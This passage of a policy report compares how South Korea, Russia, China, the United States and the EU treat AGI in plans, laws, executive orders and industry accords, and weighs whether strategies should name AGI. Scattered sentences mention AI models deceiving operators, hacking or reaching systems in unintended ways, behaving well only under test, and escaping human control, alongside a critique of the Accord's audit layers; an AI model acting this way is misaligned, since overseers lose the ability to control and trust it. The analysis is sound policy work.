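In South Korea, the term AGI entered politics through an election campaign. On 13 May 2025, the Democratic Party set up a "Korea AGI Implementation Committee" within its campaign headquarters. The committee published its pledges two weeks later, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Blueprint for Securing AGI Technology Sovereignty*. More than 100 experts had taken part in 24 subcommittees. A committee representative called the pledges a blueprint for "securing sovereignty in AGI technology" and a strategy for raising 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion).

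Few of the pledges need AGI. The committee wanted large computing centres, AI supervision of building sites, support for start-ups and a new phase of Korean pop culture made with AI. One proposal was "AGI-based" smart farming and livestock. Farming is an unlikely first use for AGI, and the term seems to have been used mainly to make "AI" sound more exciting. The pledges did include national security and safety management, and a legal framework for the AGI era. But the 100 trillion won was meant for the whole programme, so it should not be counted as AGI funding.

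The party's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June. His government's main plan aims instead to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The National AI Strategy Committee reported the plan to the cabinet on 10 February 2026, with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, according to DigitalToday. The committee later approved it for 2026 to 2028 as a statutory plan under the AI Basic Act, Jin-ho Lee reported for the same outlet. The tasks described in the two articles include protecting copyright, paying welfare benefits without an application, and letting ethical hackers report security holes. Neither article mentions AGI, but this is not enough evidence to conclude that the plan omits it, because a news summary of 99 tasks will leave most of them out.

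A ranking is a convenient goal for a government that is unsure about AGI. South Korea could rank third in the world in AI whether or not anyone builds AGI, and its officials can claim progress by comparing the country with France or Canada, without saying what AI should be able to do.

On the same day, the committee approved a "K-Moonshot" strategy that may be closer to AGI than the plan itself. The government wants to use AI to complete 12 national missions in eight fields by 2035, and one of the fields is "AI scientists". If that means software that can do original research from hypothesis to experiment, it would meet one of the eight definitions of AGI that RAND's researchers collected, but a tool that helps chemists read papers would meet none of them.

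The science ministry used the term again on 27 August 2026, when it held a meeting on "The Dawn of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Era". Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* notes that AGI has no globally agreed definition but is commonly understood as general intelligence above human level in diverse fields. That is rather more demanding than most definitions. The article also reports that industry experts expect AGI in the early to mid-2030s. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, called the AGI era "an inevitable future" and said it was time to prepare the technology, infrastructure and institutions for it.

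Three professors gave presentations:

- An AI researcher wanted more computing power and data for South Korea's best models. Public agencies would use these models, and the data from that use would help to improve them.
- A law professor proposed settling in advance how to divide the costs, responsibilities and benefits of AI among workers, companies, the people who supply data, and the state.
- A medical professor discussed changes to jobs, health care and education, and called for measures to protect young people's employment.

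The ministry discussed AGI at the meeting even though it had no agreed definition of the term and the expected date is well after the action plan ends in 2028. These are two of the usual reasons for leaving AGI out of a strategy. If the experts are right about the early 2030s, the next plan will have to cover the years just before AGI arrives, and officials would do better to start thinking about it now than in 2028.

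The minister's claim that AGI is "inevitable" is much stronger than the evidence supports. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 20% chance that, even by 2100, most of them would not agree that AGI exists. Calling AGI inevitable also makes proposals to slow its development or prohibit some versions of it seem pointless, which leaves governments to decide only how to prepare. None of the three presentations, as Money Today describes them, was about keeping control of an AGI.

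### Russia's "strong" AI

Russia's 2019 strategy aims to develop universal or "strong" AI, a goal mostly free of the ambiguity in China's wording. "Universal" might describe any software with many uses, but "strong" points to AGI. Germany, by contrast, had set strong AI aside a year earlier.

A research aim from 2019 is weak evidence of Russia's present policy, particularly because Russia has since amended the strategy. Anyone describing its current aims should therefore compare both versions and check what money, research programmes and safeguards accompany the stated aim.

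### Money, research and safeguards

The Chinese and South Korean documents differ most in what their drafters attached to the goal.

| Source | Money or computing power | Research | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, national plan (2017) | Industry targets with no link to the term | Mathematical models and theory | General aim of safe and controllable AI |
| China, Politburo (2023) | None | Development in general | Risk prevention, in the same sentence |
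| Beijing, city measures (2023) | Shared and subsidised computing, data | Theory, agents, embodied and brain-inspired AI | Model tests, security assessments, alignment research |
| China, five-year plan (2026) | None linked to the term | "Explore" development paths | General rules on AI risk in another chapter |
| South Korea, Democratic Party (2025) | A strategy to raise 100 trillion won for all its AI proposals | "Sovereignty in AGI technology" | National security and safety management |
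| South Korea, ministry meeting (2026) | A speaker's call for more computing power | Better domestic models | Proposals on jobs, health care and education |

Beijing's city government made the most specific commitments, probably because it was best able to keep them. Many of China's leading AI companies and institutes are in the city, and officials could ask them what they needed. Comparing the city's plans with the national five-year plan is a little unfair, because the national plan also covers subjects such as pig farming and cruise ships, and even planners who cared about AGI would probably have given it only a short phrase. Still, the comparison shows that practical support is found mostly in local policy, which a foreign analyst who read only national strategies would miss.

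Part of one chapter in China's five-year plan covers AI governance, including risk management throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These rules would apply to an AGI as to any other AI system. AI Safety in China welcomes them but notes that the only specific dangers in the plan are misuse of data, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The plan's twelve characters about AGI don't mention loss of control, but two people raised it elsewhere at the same annual meetings. The industry minister insisted that AI must remain under human control, and Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could escape that control.

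Chinese ministries usually turn a five-year plan into more detailed programmes, which should help show what the planners meant by *tongyong* AI. The ministries will have read the phrase as AGI if they fund work on new theory and general agents, as Beijing did, and as general-purpose AI if they fund bigger language models for hospitals and factories.

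## The United States: what plans, Congress and the White House say

US government documents, like China's, differ in how they treat AGI. The federal government's AI plan never uses the term, but Congress has ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, and since September 2026 the president has required officials to call every kind of AI "super intelligence". Someone who read only one of these documents could conclude that the government had never considered AGI, was studying its military effects, or believed superintelligence had already arrived.

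### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the names of President Trump's science adviser, AI adviser and national security adviser. Its 23 pages of text do not contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "strong AI" or "human-level". "General-purpose" appears twice, once about models that help scientists form hypotheses and once in the economists' sense, in a comparison of AI with earlier technologies that needed new infrastructure.

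America's AI Action Plan does discuss advanced systems, which it calls "frontier" or "the most powerful" AI. It says they may pose new national security risks "in the near future", especially by helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models together with the companies that build them. According to the plan, the dangers in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have, because American companies are ahead. The plan also calls for agencies to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects, test foreign models for hidden backdoors and recruit leading AI researchers. Of the four treatments of AGI in this report, the plan fits replacement, because it discusses "frontier" AI instead.

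Most of these dangers come from people who misuse AI. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had directed the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, to test frontier models for a broader set of dangers. The tests were to cover help with cyberattacks and weapons, but also the ability to act maliciously on their own and to automate the development of other dangerous models. The Action Plan doesn't list the last two, which are much closer to what people fear from AGI.

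The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a section on research. The White House admits that engineers often can't explain why a frontier model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control of AI systems and ways to make them harder to manipulate. Researchers who worry about AGI want much the same work, but the White House justifies it by its usefulness to the military, which can't easily rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. This difference could affect how much research officials consider enough, because a general who wants a dependable system for analysing satellite images may be satisfied long before somebody who fears that a model will deceive its operators.

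The White House foresees AI complementing Americans' work, "not replacing it". The Canadian government has much the same aim, which AGI would make much harder to achieve. The White House evidently has some doubts, because it also recommends rapid retraining for workers whom AI displaces. It wants a new research hub in the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". The hub could include AGI in its scenarios without any change to the plan, but it could also consider nothing beyond moderately better chatbots.

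### Why the plan might leave AGI out

The White House doesn't explain why the plan leaves out AGI. The introduction comes closest when it describes the plan as a set of goals "for near-term execution by the Federal government". This resembles the argument from timing, but it is weaker evidence than the forecast that the American council published in 2016. The sentence limits the plan to what the government will do soon and doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, so a drafter who expected AGI in 2028 could also have written it.

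The plan says that slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, is holding AI back more than the supply of models, and it calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. The Canadian strategy of a year later has a similar focus, but the White House, unlike Canada, also wants the country to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to discover "new and transformative paradigms" for AI. The plan could easily have mentioned AGI under either of these two goals, as the European Commission did in its case for gigafactories.

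The drafters may have left out AGI because they already had a more effective justification. They describe a race for global dominance and compare it with the space race. A government that cites this race to argue for data centres and power stations gains little by adding a disputed prediction about human-level machines. This is a guess, but it fits the narrower explanation from the Canadian and European plans, that drafters name AGI where the term helps them.

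On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an order on exporting American AI. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025, George Mason University copy) calls for leadership in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities". The plan has a different purpose but also uses "frontier" for the most advanced systems, so the word was probably the administration's ordinary term and not one drafter's way of avoiding "AGI".

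### Proposals and orders in 2026

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for AI legislation, which have no legal force until Congress acts on them. According to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), they promote innovation without new regulatory bodies and would replace state AI laws with federal standards. Replacing state laws would affect AGI whether or not the recommendations mention it. If Congress overrode California's law without enacting something similar, officials would lose one of the few legal ways they have to learn about an AGI that its developer never released.

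The next step was the White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, Trump wrote that "advanced AI capabilities" make the country stronger but also raise new national security considerations. The measures are mainly about cybersecurity. They include an information clearinghouse and classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. "Advanced" is even looser than "frontier" because it sets no level of ability, so officials can apply it to whichever capabilities concern them at the time.

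Part of the policy is also secret. A voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems supports the June order, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems. The reviewers could be testing for signs of AGI, or only for skill at breaking into computers. Outsiders can't tell which, because the government hasn't released the framework. They can't check the classified benchmarks either, so the absence of AGI from published American policy is less informative in 2026 than it was in 2025.

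### Congress puts AGI in a defence law

Advisers to Congress had been much more willing to use the term. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race for AGI and acquire it. The commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This description combines two different levels of ability. An AI as good as an ordinary lawyer, accountant and engineer would meet the first, but the second would require it to beat the best living mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, which would be close to superintelligence. A government spending billions on the programme would want to know which level it was aiming for. The case for a race also depends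 on what China is doing, and China's five-year plan of 2026 puts adoption first.

Congress passed something far more modest. On 31 July 2025, eight days after the Action Plan appeared, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have given the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. According to Congress Docket, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have led it, with members from the military services and the offices for research, intelligence, procurement and finance.

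A version of this proposal stayed in the annual defence bill after negotiations between the House and the Senate. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported in December that the panel, by then called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", would look at the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. The bill became law on 18 December 2025 as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, and section 1535 creates the committee.

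The committee must still study AGI despite its change of name. According to ARI, its tasks include analysing how and when AGI might develop and assessing how close adversaries and competitors are to it. ETO, which runs the AGORA archive, adds that the committee must write policies for adopting, governing and reducing the risks of advanced AI systems, "including those approaching artificial general intelligence". Congress therefore named AGI both as a danger and as something the armed forces might want to use. Lawfare summarises the work as forecasting, studying threats and generally planning for such systems, which is roughly what Britain promised to do across government in its 2021 strategy.

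The lack of an agreed definition of AGI matters far less in Section 1535 than it would in a law that imposes duties on companies, because the section applies mainly to the government. If the committee decides that a model is approaching AGI, no company will be fined and no judge will have to review the decision. The word "approaching" also lets the committee start work before anyone claims to have built an AGI, though it would work badly in a licensing law, where developers could keep disputing whether it applied to their models.

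The committee had to be created by 1 April 2026, and it must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). A committee that started on time would have held three or four meetings before reporting, which is enough to collect and compare forecasts but probably not to rewrite much military doctrine. In 2016, the American council had asked for regular reports to senior officials on milestones towards general AI. Congress has now required something similar, but from soldiers and defence officials, whom the law doesn't make responsible for unemployment or schools.

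Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, explain that the defence act is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year, so legislators add measures to it that might not pass on their own. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many of them about faster adoption. Section 1535 is in a title on "Cyberspace-Related Matters", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A researcher comparing national AI strategies would have little reason to look there. The committee shows that Faveri and Bhasin's suggestion about national security can hold for AGI, since the United States put the subject in a defence document and left it out of its general plan.

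The plan came first, and the committee began as a senator's bill, so it doesn't follow that the White House left AGI out because Congress was dealing with it. The two branches wrote these documents for different purposes, and "the American position on AGI" may be little more than what each put in writing that year.

### How AI became "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order to replace it with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his explanation that AI is "not artificial" but "very powerful", and the White House's explanation that the new name conveys the technology's "true capabilities". The government's explanation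 is compatible with the one in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which describes the change as an attempt to improve a bad image and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

The order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't require them to alter existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, so the Action Plan can keep the term "AI".

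The order defines superintelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the clause quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives the federal definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This is nearly identical to the OECD's definition and makes no comparison with human beings. Under the order, a bakery's program for predicting bread sales and a licence-plate reader therefore both count as superintelligence.

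In the order's introduction, Trump writes that frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that as they improve they "increasingly represent" a new era of superintelligence. The order's definition, which determines which systems agencies have to rename, includes no such claim about what the best models can do. The White House was already using the new term that week for America.gov, a website where people can ask questions about government services. The site is planned to handle passport renewals, which narrow software can easily do.

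The order uses the name of the most ambitious possibility for the entire field of AI. This usage fits none of the four treatments of AGI, because the order neither discusses machines that match or exceed people as a policy problem nor sets them aside.

| Document | Date | Wording | Treatment of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | "Frontier" and "most powerful" AI systems | Replaced |
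| Defence act, section 1535 | December 2025 | AGI, in the committee's tasks | Named, as a risk and as something to use |
| Order on innovation and security | June 2026 | "Advanced AI capabilities" | Not classified |
| Order on terminology | September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" for all AI | None of the four |

The order complicates keyword searches of federal policy. In documents written after September 2026, a search for "super intelligence" will find plans for chatbots and tax software, while a search for "artificial intelligence" may miss AI policies altogether. Researchers will have to search for and interpret these terms differently in American texts from before and after the order.

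The definition may not last. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until about 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of superintelligence. In the draft, the adviser had to assess whether the new term should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that only Congress can change the statute and that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal.

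If officials define superintelligence in its usual sense, as AI far beyond human ability, and substitute it for "artificial intelligence" in existing laws, statutes written to govern today's systems would apply to almost nothing. If they instead give the new term the current broad definition of AI, the laws would still work, but Congress would need another word for machines that surpass people. It would be more sensible to define the two terms separately. That would also give federal law a usable definition of superintelligence, though the drafters would face all the difficulties of defining AGI in law.

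Trump has tried to spread the term "super intelligence" beyond the government. Arnold & Porter report that on 8 October he wrote that the White House considers people who say "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he announced no penalty. After the midterm elections he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. Under such a rule, a company that sells customer-service software and a laboratory trying to build machines cleverer than any human might have to describe their products to investors in the same words, though investors have good reason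 to want the two distinguished.

### The Accord and the Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence bears the same date as the order on terminology. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the contents better, because the companies' promises concern "frontier models". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of controls that each company is to set up:

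- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

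None of these passages defines superintelligence or sets a level of ability at which the duties begin. This is not a great defect in a voluntary promise, since the companies know which of their models are the most advanced. The commitment to monitor models during training is valuable because it covers systems that no customer has used. The companies also promise to make sure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. This promise responds directly to the events of the summer and covers what a model does by itself, which the Action Plan's evaluations left out.

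The audits are limited because each company decides what its controls are meant to do, and the outside evaluator checks only whether they do it. If a laboratory's only control were a one-day test for hacking ability, the auditor could truthfully confirm that the test took place and worked as designed. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere might pass all four layers. As The Tribune quotes them, none of the four requires a company to tell the government what it has found.

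The Accord is not law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. Arnold & Porter think such promises can still influence what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even by companies that never signed. The signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Because the Accord covers frontier models, Congress would have to decide which models those are if it codified the text.

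Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It appears to be a task force on AI in general, rather than on machines that surpass people. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* attributes the name to the president's attempt to rename AI. The timing supports this reading, since Trump had promised an AI task force about a month before, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and the new name came after the order on terminology.

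The Force is supposed to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead and to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the civil service's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's deadline to report on AGI.

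The two reports could easily overlap. The Senate's original bill would have given the Pentagon's head of research, who is now on the Force, a seat on the AGI committee. If the Force draws on the committee's work, AGI could enter general American policy for the first time since 2016. But the Force's published task doesn't require this, and it has to consult churches and power companies within four months, so it may well concentrate on jobs, children and electricity prices. Clayton told the press that "the risk of not being first is high".

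The United States also uses the new vocabulary in diplomacy, calling its talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names mean the same thing under the American order's definition, so the American name is not evidence that the governments have agreed to discuss machines beyond human control, although they may do so.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

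Some members of Congress use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) that would pause the most advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and would last until a federal system of safety reviews was working. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

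The pause uses the same compute threshold as the EU's rules on systemic risk, which is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could therefore be a crime during the pause, although the states' frontier rules would not apply to it. The compute threshold makes the pause fairly easy to apply, but it wouldn't work for the permanent ban, because a law that forbids superintelligence forever has to define superintelligence. With prison sentences this long, judges would insist on a precise definition.

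A federal ban on "superintelligence" could also conflict with the president's terminology. Taken literally, the executive branch's definition would extend the ban even to spam filters. The order avoids this because it defers to any law that provides otherwise, so a definition in the statute would prevail. Even so, legislators who want to regulate superintelligence in the usual sense will first have to explain that their bill doesn't cover all AI.

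Both bills were still in committee when Democrats won control of the House and the Senate in November 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to the result by calling for the pause, the ban and a Department of Artificial Intelligence, but her call doesn't show that voters wanted any of them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Yet Landes notes that communities passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which are not objections to AGI.

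The new majority hasn't agreed on who in Congress should handle the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from their committees. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, including the two on superintelligence, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Section 1535 is already law, so its deadline stands, and the Pentagon's report on AGI should reach the new Congress within its first month.

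## Whether strategies should mention AGI

The White House drew both praise and criticism for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan. A week later, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the omission "a good thing". Critics thought the White House had avoided the most important question about AI. The two sides are partly addressing different issues. Supporters of the omission object to a word that nobody can define, while critics worry that AI may one day do most mental work as well as people. A strategy can discuss that possibility without using the word.

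### Does AGI distract from adoption?

The CNAS commentary bases its argument on AGI's lack of a definition. Most attempts to define AGI depend on a hypothetical ability to outperform people at nearly all tasks, so people expect sudden upheaval once AI can do this. AI companies add to the alarm with warnings such as the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that entry-level jobs would soon shrink dramatically. Worried students and schools then hurry to use the companies' products. The companies gain users, data and revenue, while the country still lacks a careful plan for using AI.

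This may well describe how schools respond to headlines, but it is less convincing as a description of government plans. For example, the European Commission named AGI in its 2025 action plan without neglecting adoption.

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* makes a similar case about research. It describes AGI as a thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals, and cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of experts would rather prioritise AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. This is a good reason for a government not to make AGI a research goal, but not to leave AGI out of its strategy, since people who think companies shouldn't pursue AGI may especially want the government to prepare in case they succeed.

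A better reply to CNAS is that a country can plan for both adoption and AGI. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a RAND paper, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) agree that most of the gains will come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government and the armed forces, and that this may take longer than enthusiasts claim. They also want a national strategy that covers AGI and superintelligence, which they call the "ultimate expressions" of AI.

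Even adoption decisions can depend on what a government expects from AGI. A hospital might be able to buy a narrow scheduling system for €1 million a year on a ten-year contract, or for €1.2 million a year on a three-year one. If nothing much better appears, the long contract saves €200,000 a year. But if a general system could do the same job and most of the other office work in four years' time, the long contract would leave the hospital paying until year ten for something it no longer needed. A ministry that advises hospitals on AI has to assume something about whether and when such a system will arrive, even if it never writes the assumption down.

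### Does naming AGI feed a race or help the companies?

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticises American national security circles for treating competition with China as a sprint, which they think the first country to introduce AGI will win, probably within a few years. The paper proposes treating it as a marathon in which countries compete to use AI most widely.

Whether a strategy describes AI competition as a sprint or a marathon affects how much caution a government can tolerate. If a safety test delays a new model by three months, the delay might decide a two-year sprint, because it takes up an eighth of the time, but it is little more than 1% of a 20-year marathon. A strategy that presents AGI as a finish line therefore gives officials a reason to skip the test.

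The *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (June 2026), which asks the leaders of the European Parliament for a standing committee on AI and robotics, shows how easily the term AGI leads to this kind of thinking. It connects the possible development of AGI and superintelligence with "historical contests for strategic supremacy", then says Europe is behind its competitors in investment, infrastructure and industrial scale.

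Governments can start an AI race without mentioning AGI. The White House compared AI with the space race in a plan that never mentions AGI. That omission also makes it hard to accept the claim in Asia Times' *US chasing AGI myth while China builds the AI future* that the United States is increasingly organising its AI strategy around AGI. How a strategy describes AGI probably matters more than whether it mentions the term. The British strategy of 2021 named AGI only as a long-term risk, which seems unlikely to have made anyone build it faster.

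The argument about marketing has better support. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, interest in AGI revived in the 2010s when companies such as OpenAI began using the term, first as shorthand for machines that would rival human intelligence and later in their marketing. A government that repeats the term gives it some official credibility. The Commission's action plan is a poor example for those who want governments to name AGI, because it mentions AGI only where the term helps justify buying very large computers.

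If a government's strategy doesn't mention AGI, AI companies are left to define it and to announce that they have built it when that suits them. A government that had already published its own description of AGI, and the evidence it would want to see, could assess such a claim instead of simply welcoming or dismissing it.

Some company statements favour slower development. In her State of the Union speech of September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited unnamed chief executives who had told the EU that it was time to slow down work on self-improving models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Scientists had objected that her 2025 forecast relied on executives, and the same objection applies here, since a company that is ahead may benefit if everyone slows down. An independent assessment would have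 given her stronger evidence in both cases.

### What the critics of omission want

*Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, from the free-market think tank AEI, accepts that the American plan may be adequate for today's models. But it argues that the plan leaves the country exposed to machines that could outthink their creators and act against their wishes, a risk it describes only as "likely not zero". The Insurance Journal column *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) adds that the government should pay for research on understanding such systems, because companies earn less from that research than from building them.

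Kelly and Martin, in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, base a stronger demand on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a grave danger before anyone has proved it. They argue that AGI has a non-trivial chance of threatening humanity's existence, and that this is enough to require global control of research that comes close to AGI. But the principle doesn't identify which course is cautious. An American general might argue that the gravest danger is an AGI under Chinese control, and that caution therefore means building one first.

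Mazarr and Agachi make a more modest criticism. They credit the White House with a wide range of useful short- and medium-term steps, but argue that plans for promoting a technology don't fully address how it will affect the country. They offer six archetypal strategies to help officials think about the alternatives. This is useful under uncertainty because officials can compare the strategies without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly argues that policymakers should debate competing strategies now because nobody can know exactly how AI will develop.

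Defenders of the American plan could fairly say that it was only meant to guide federal agencies in the near term, and that Congress has since told the Pentagon to study AGI. But nobody has given the labour or education departments a similar task. AGI was also already under discussion when the White House was preparing the plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan*, a set of recommendations for it, gave three reasons why the plan was urgent: competition with China, barriers to adoption and the unique nature of AGI. The White House built much of the plan around the first two but left out AGI.

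Mazarr and Agachi also recommend "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking however AI develops. The Centre for Future Generations applied the same test to its twenty European measures, using scenarios that range from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. The more a government can do through such steps, the less it needs to say about AGI. But the test excludes measures that would be worthwhile only if AGI arrived, which are the ones a strategy that doesn't mention AGI is most likely to lack.

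### The proposed European report and the Commission's response

Negele and colleagues go further than the American critics because they want a whole report on AGI. They judged Europe's preparedness by its awareness of progress in frontier AI, its competitive position and the quality of its strategies, and found it inadequate on all three. European models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and attracts about 6% of global AI venture capital. The EU's AI Office has fewer resources and a less focused mandate than the British institute.

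They propose that the president of the Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" on the model of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A prominent and independent lead author would have a small expert team and about six months, and would present the results to the heads of government in the European Council. The report would answer three questions:

- How can Europe benefit economically from AGI without becoming dependent on others?
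- How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
- How can it strengthen international stability and shared prosperity?

Negele and colleagues reasonably argue for starting with a report, because governments could spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and then find that the technology had changed. Governments may also have time for only a few large decisions before AGI arrives, so a mistake would be hard to correct.

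An obvious objection to commissioning a report on AGI is that European governments are bad at acting on the reports they commission. Negele and colleagues themselves cite a count by the Draghi Observatory, which found that the EU had fully carried out only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations (11.2%) after a year. They reply that Draghi's report still changed how people in Brussels discuss competitiveness. But the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) examined 27 of Draghi's measures on AI and advanced technology and found the most progress where the EU could pass laws or raise capital, and the least where governments had to coordinate or reform demand. An AGI report's recommendations would probably require a great deal of coordination, including on defence and taxation, and EU tax measures generally need every member state's consent.

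The report's low cost weakens that objection. Draghi had a dedicated team of 11 Commission staff. Negele and colleagues suggest paying AI specialists several times normal EU salaries, but even at those rates, a similar team would cost very little compared with a single €4 billion gigafactory.

A year after the proposal, the Commission does not appear to have answered it, but on 30 November 2026 it did receive another high-level report on AI, from Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the supervisory board of Siemens. The Commission had appointed him as an unpaid adviser until March 2027, according to its *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. According to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), Snabe's blueprint contains ten proposals for spreading AI in fields such as health care, farming and manufacturing, with steps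 for the next twelve months. He delivered it about four months early because AI was moving so fast.

The blueprint has some features Negele and colleagues wanted, including a well-known author and short deadlines, but Snabe was answering a different question. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports his figures for the most advanced AI models: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the UK. He concluded that Europe should concentrate on its strengths in industry and research instead of only trying to build the largest models. The blueprint is advisory, and a public consultation runs until 22 January 2027.

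The Commission is nevertheless working on parts of all three of Negele and colleagues' questions. On dependence, von der Leyen said when she received the blueprint that access to the best models was "a question of geopolitical power" (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). On stability, she promised in September to work with Canada, the UK and others on early warning and on evaluating and verifying advanced models (Help Net Security).

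A Commission expert raised the question about social change in private on 28 August 2026, asking the heads of the commissioners' offices which of their assumptions might fail if cognitive work became drastically cheaper, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект, за да ускори икономическия растеж*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by Politico. This is close to the main economic question about AGI, so some officials are evidently thinking about it. But Negele and colleagues are criticising scattered work of this kind when they call Europe's strategies fragmented.

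### Three measures that might need AGI

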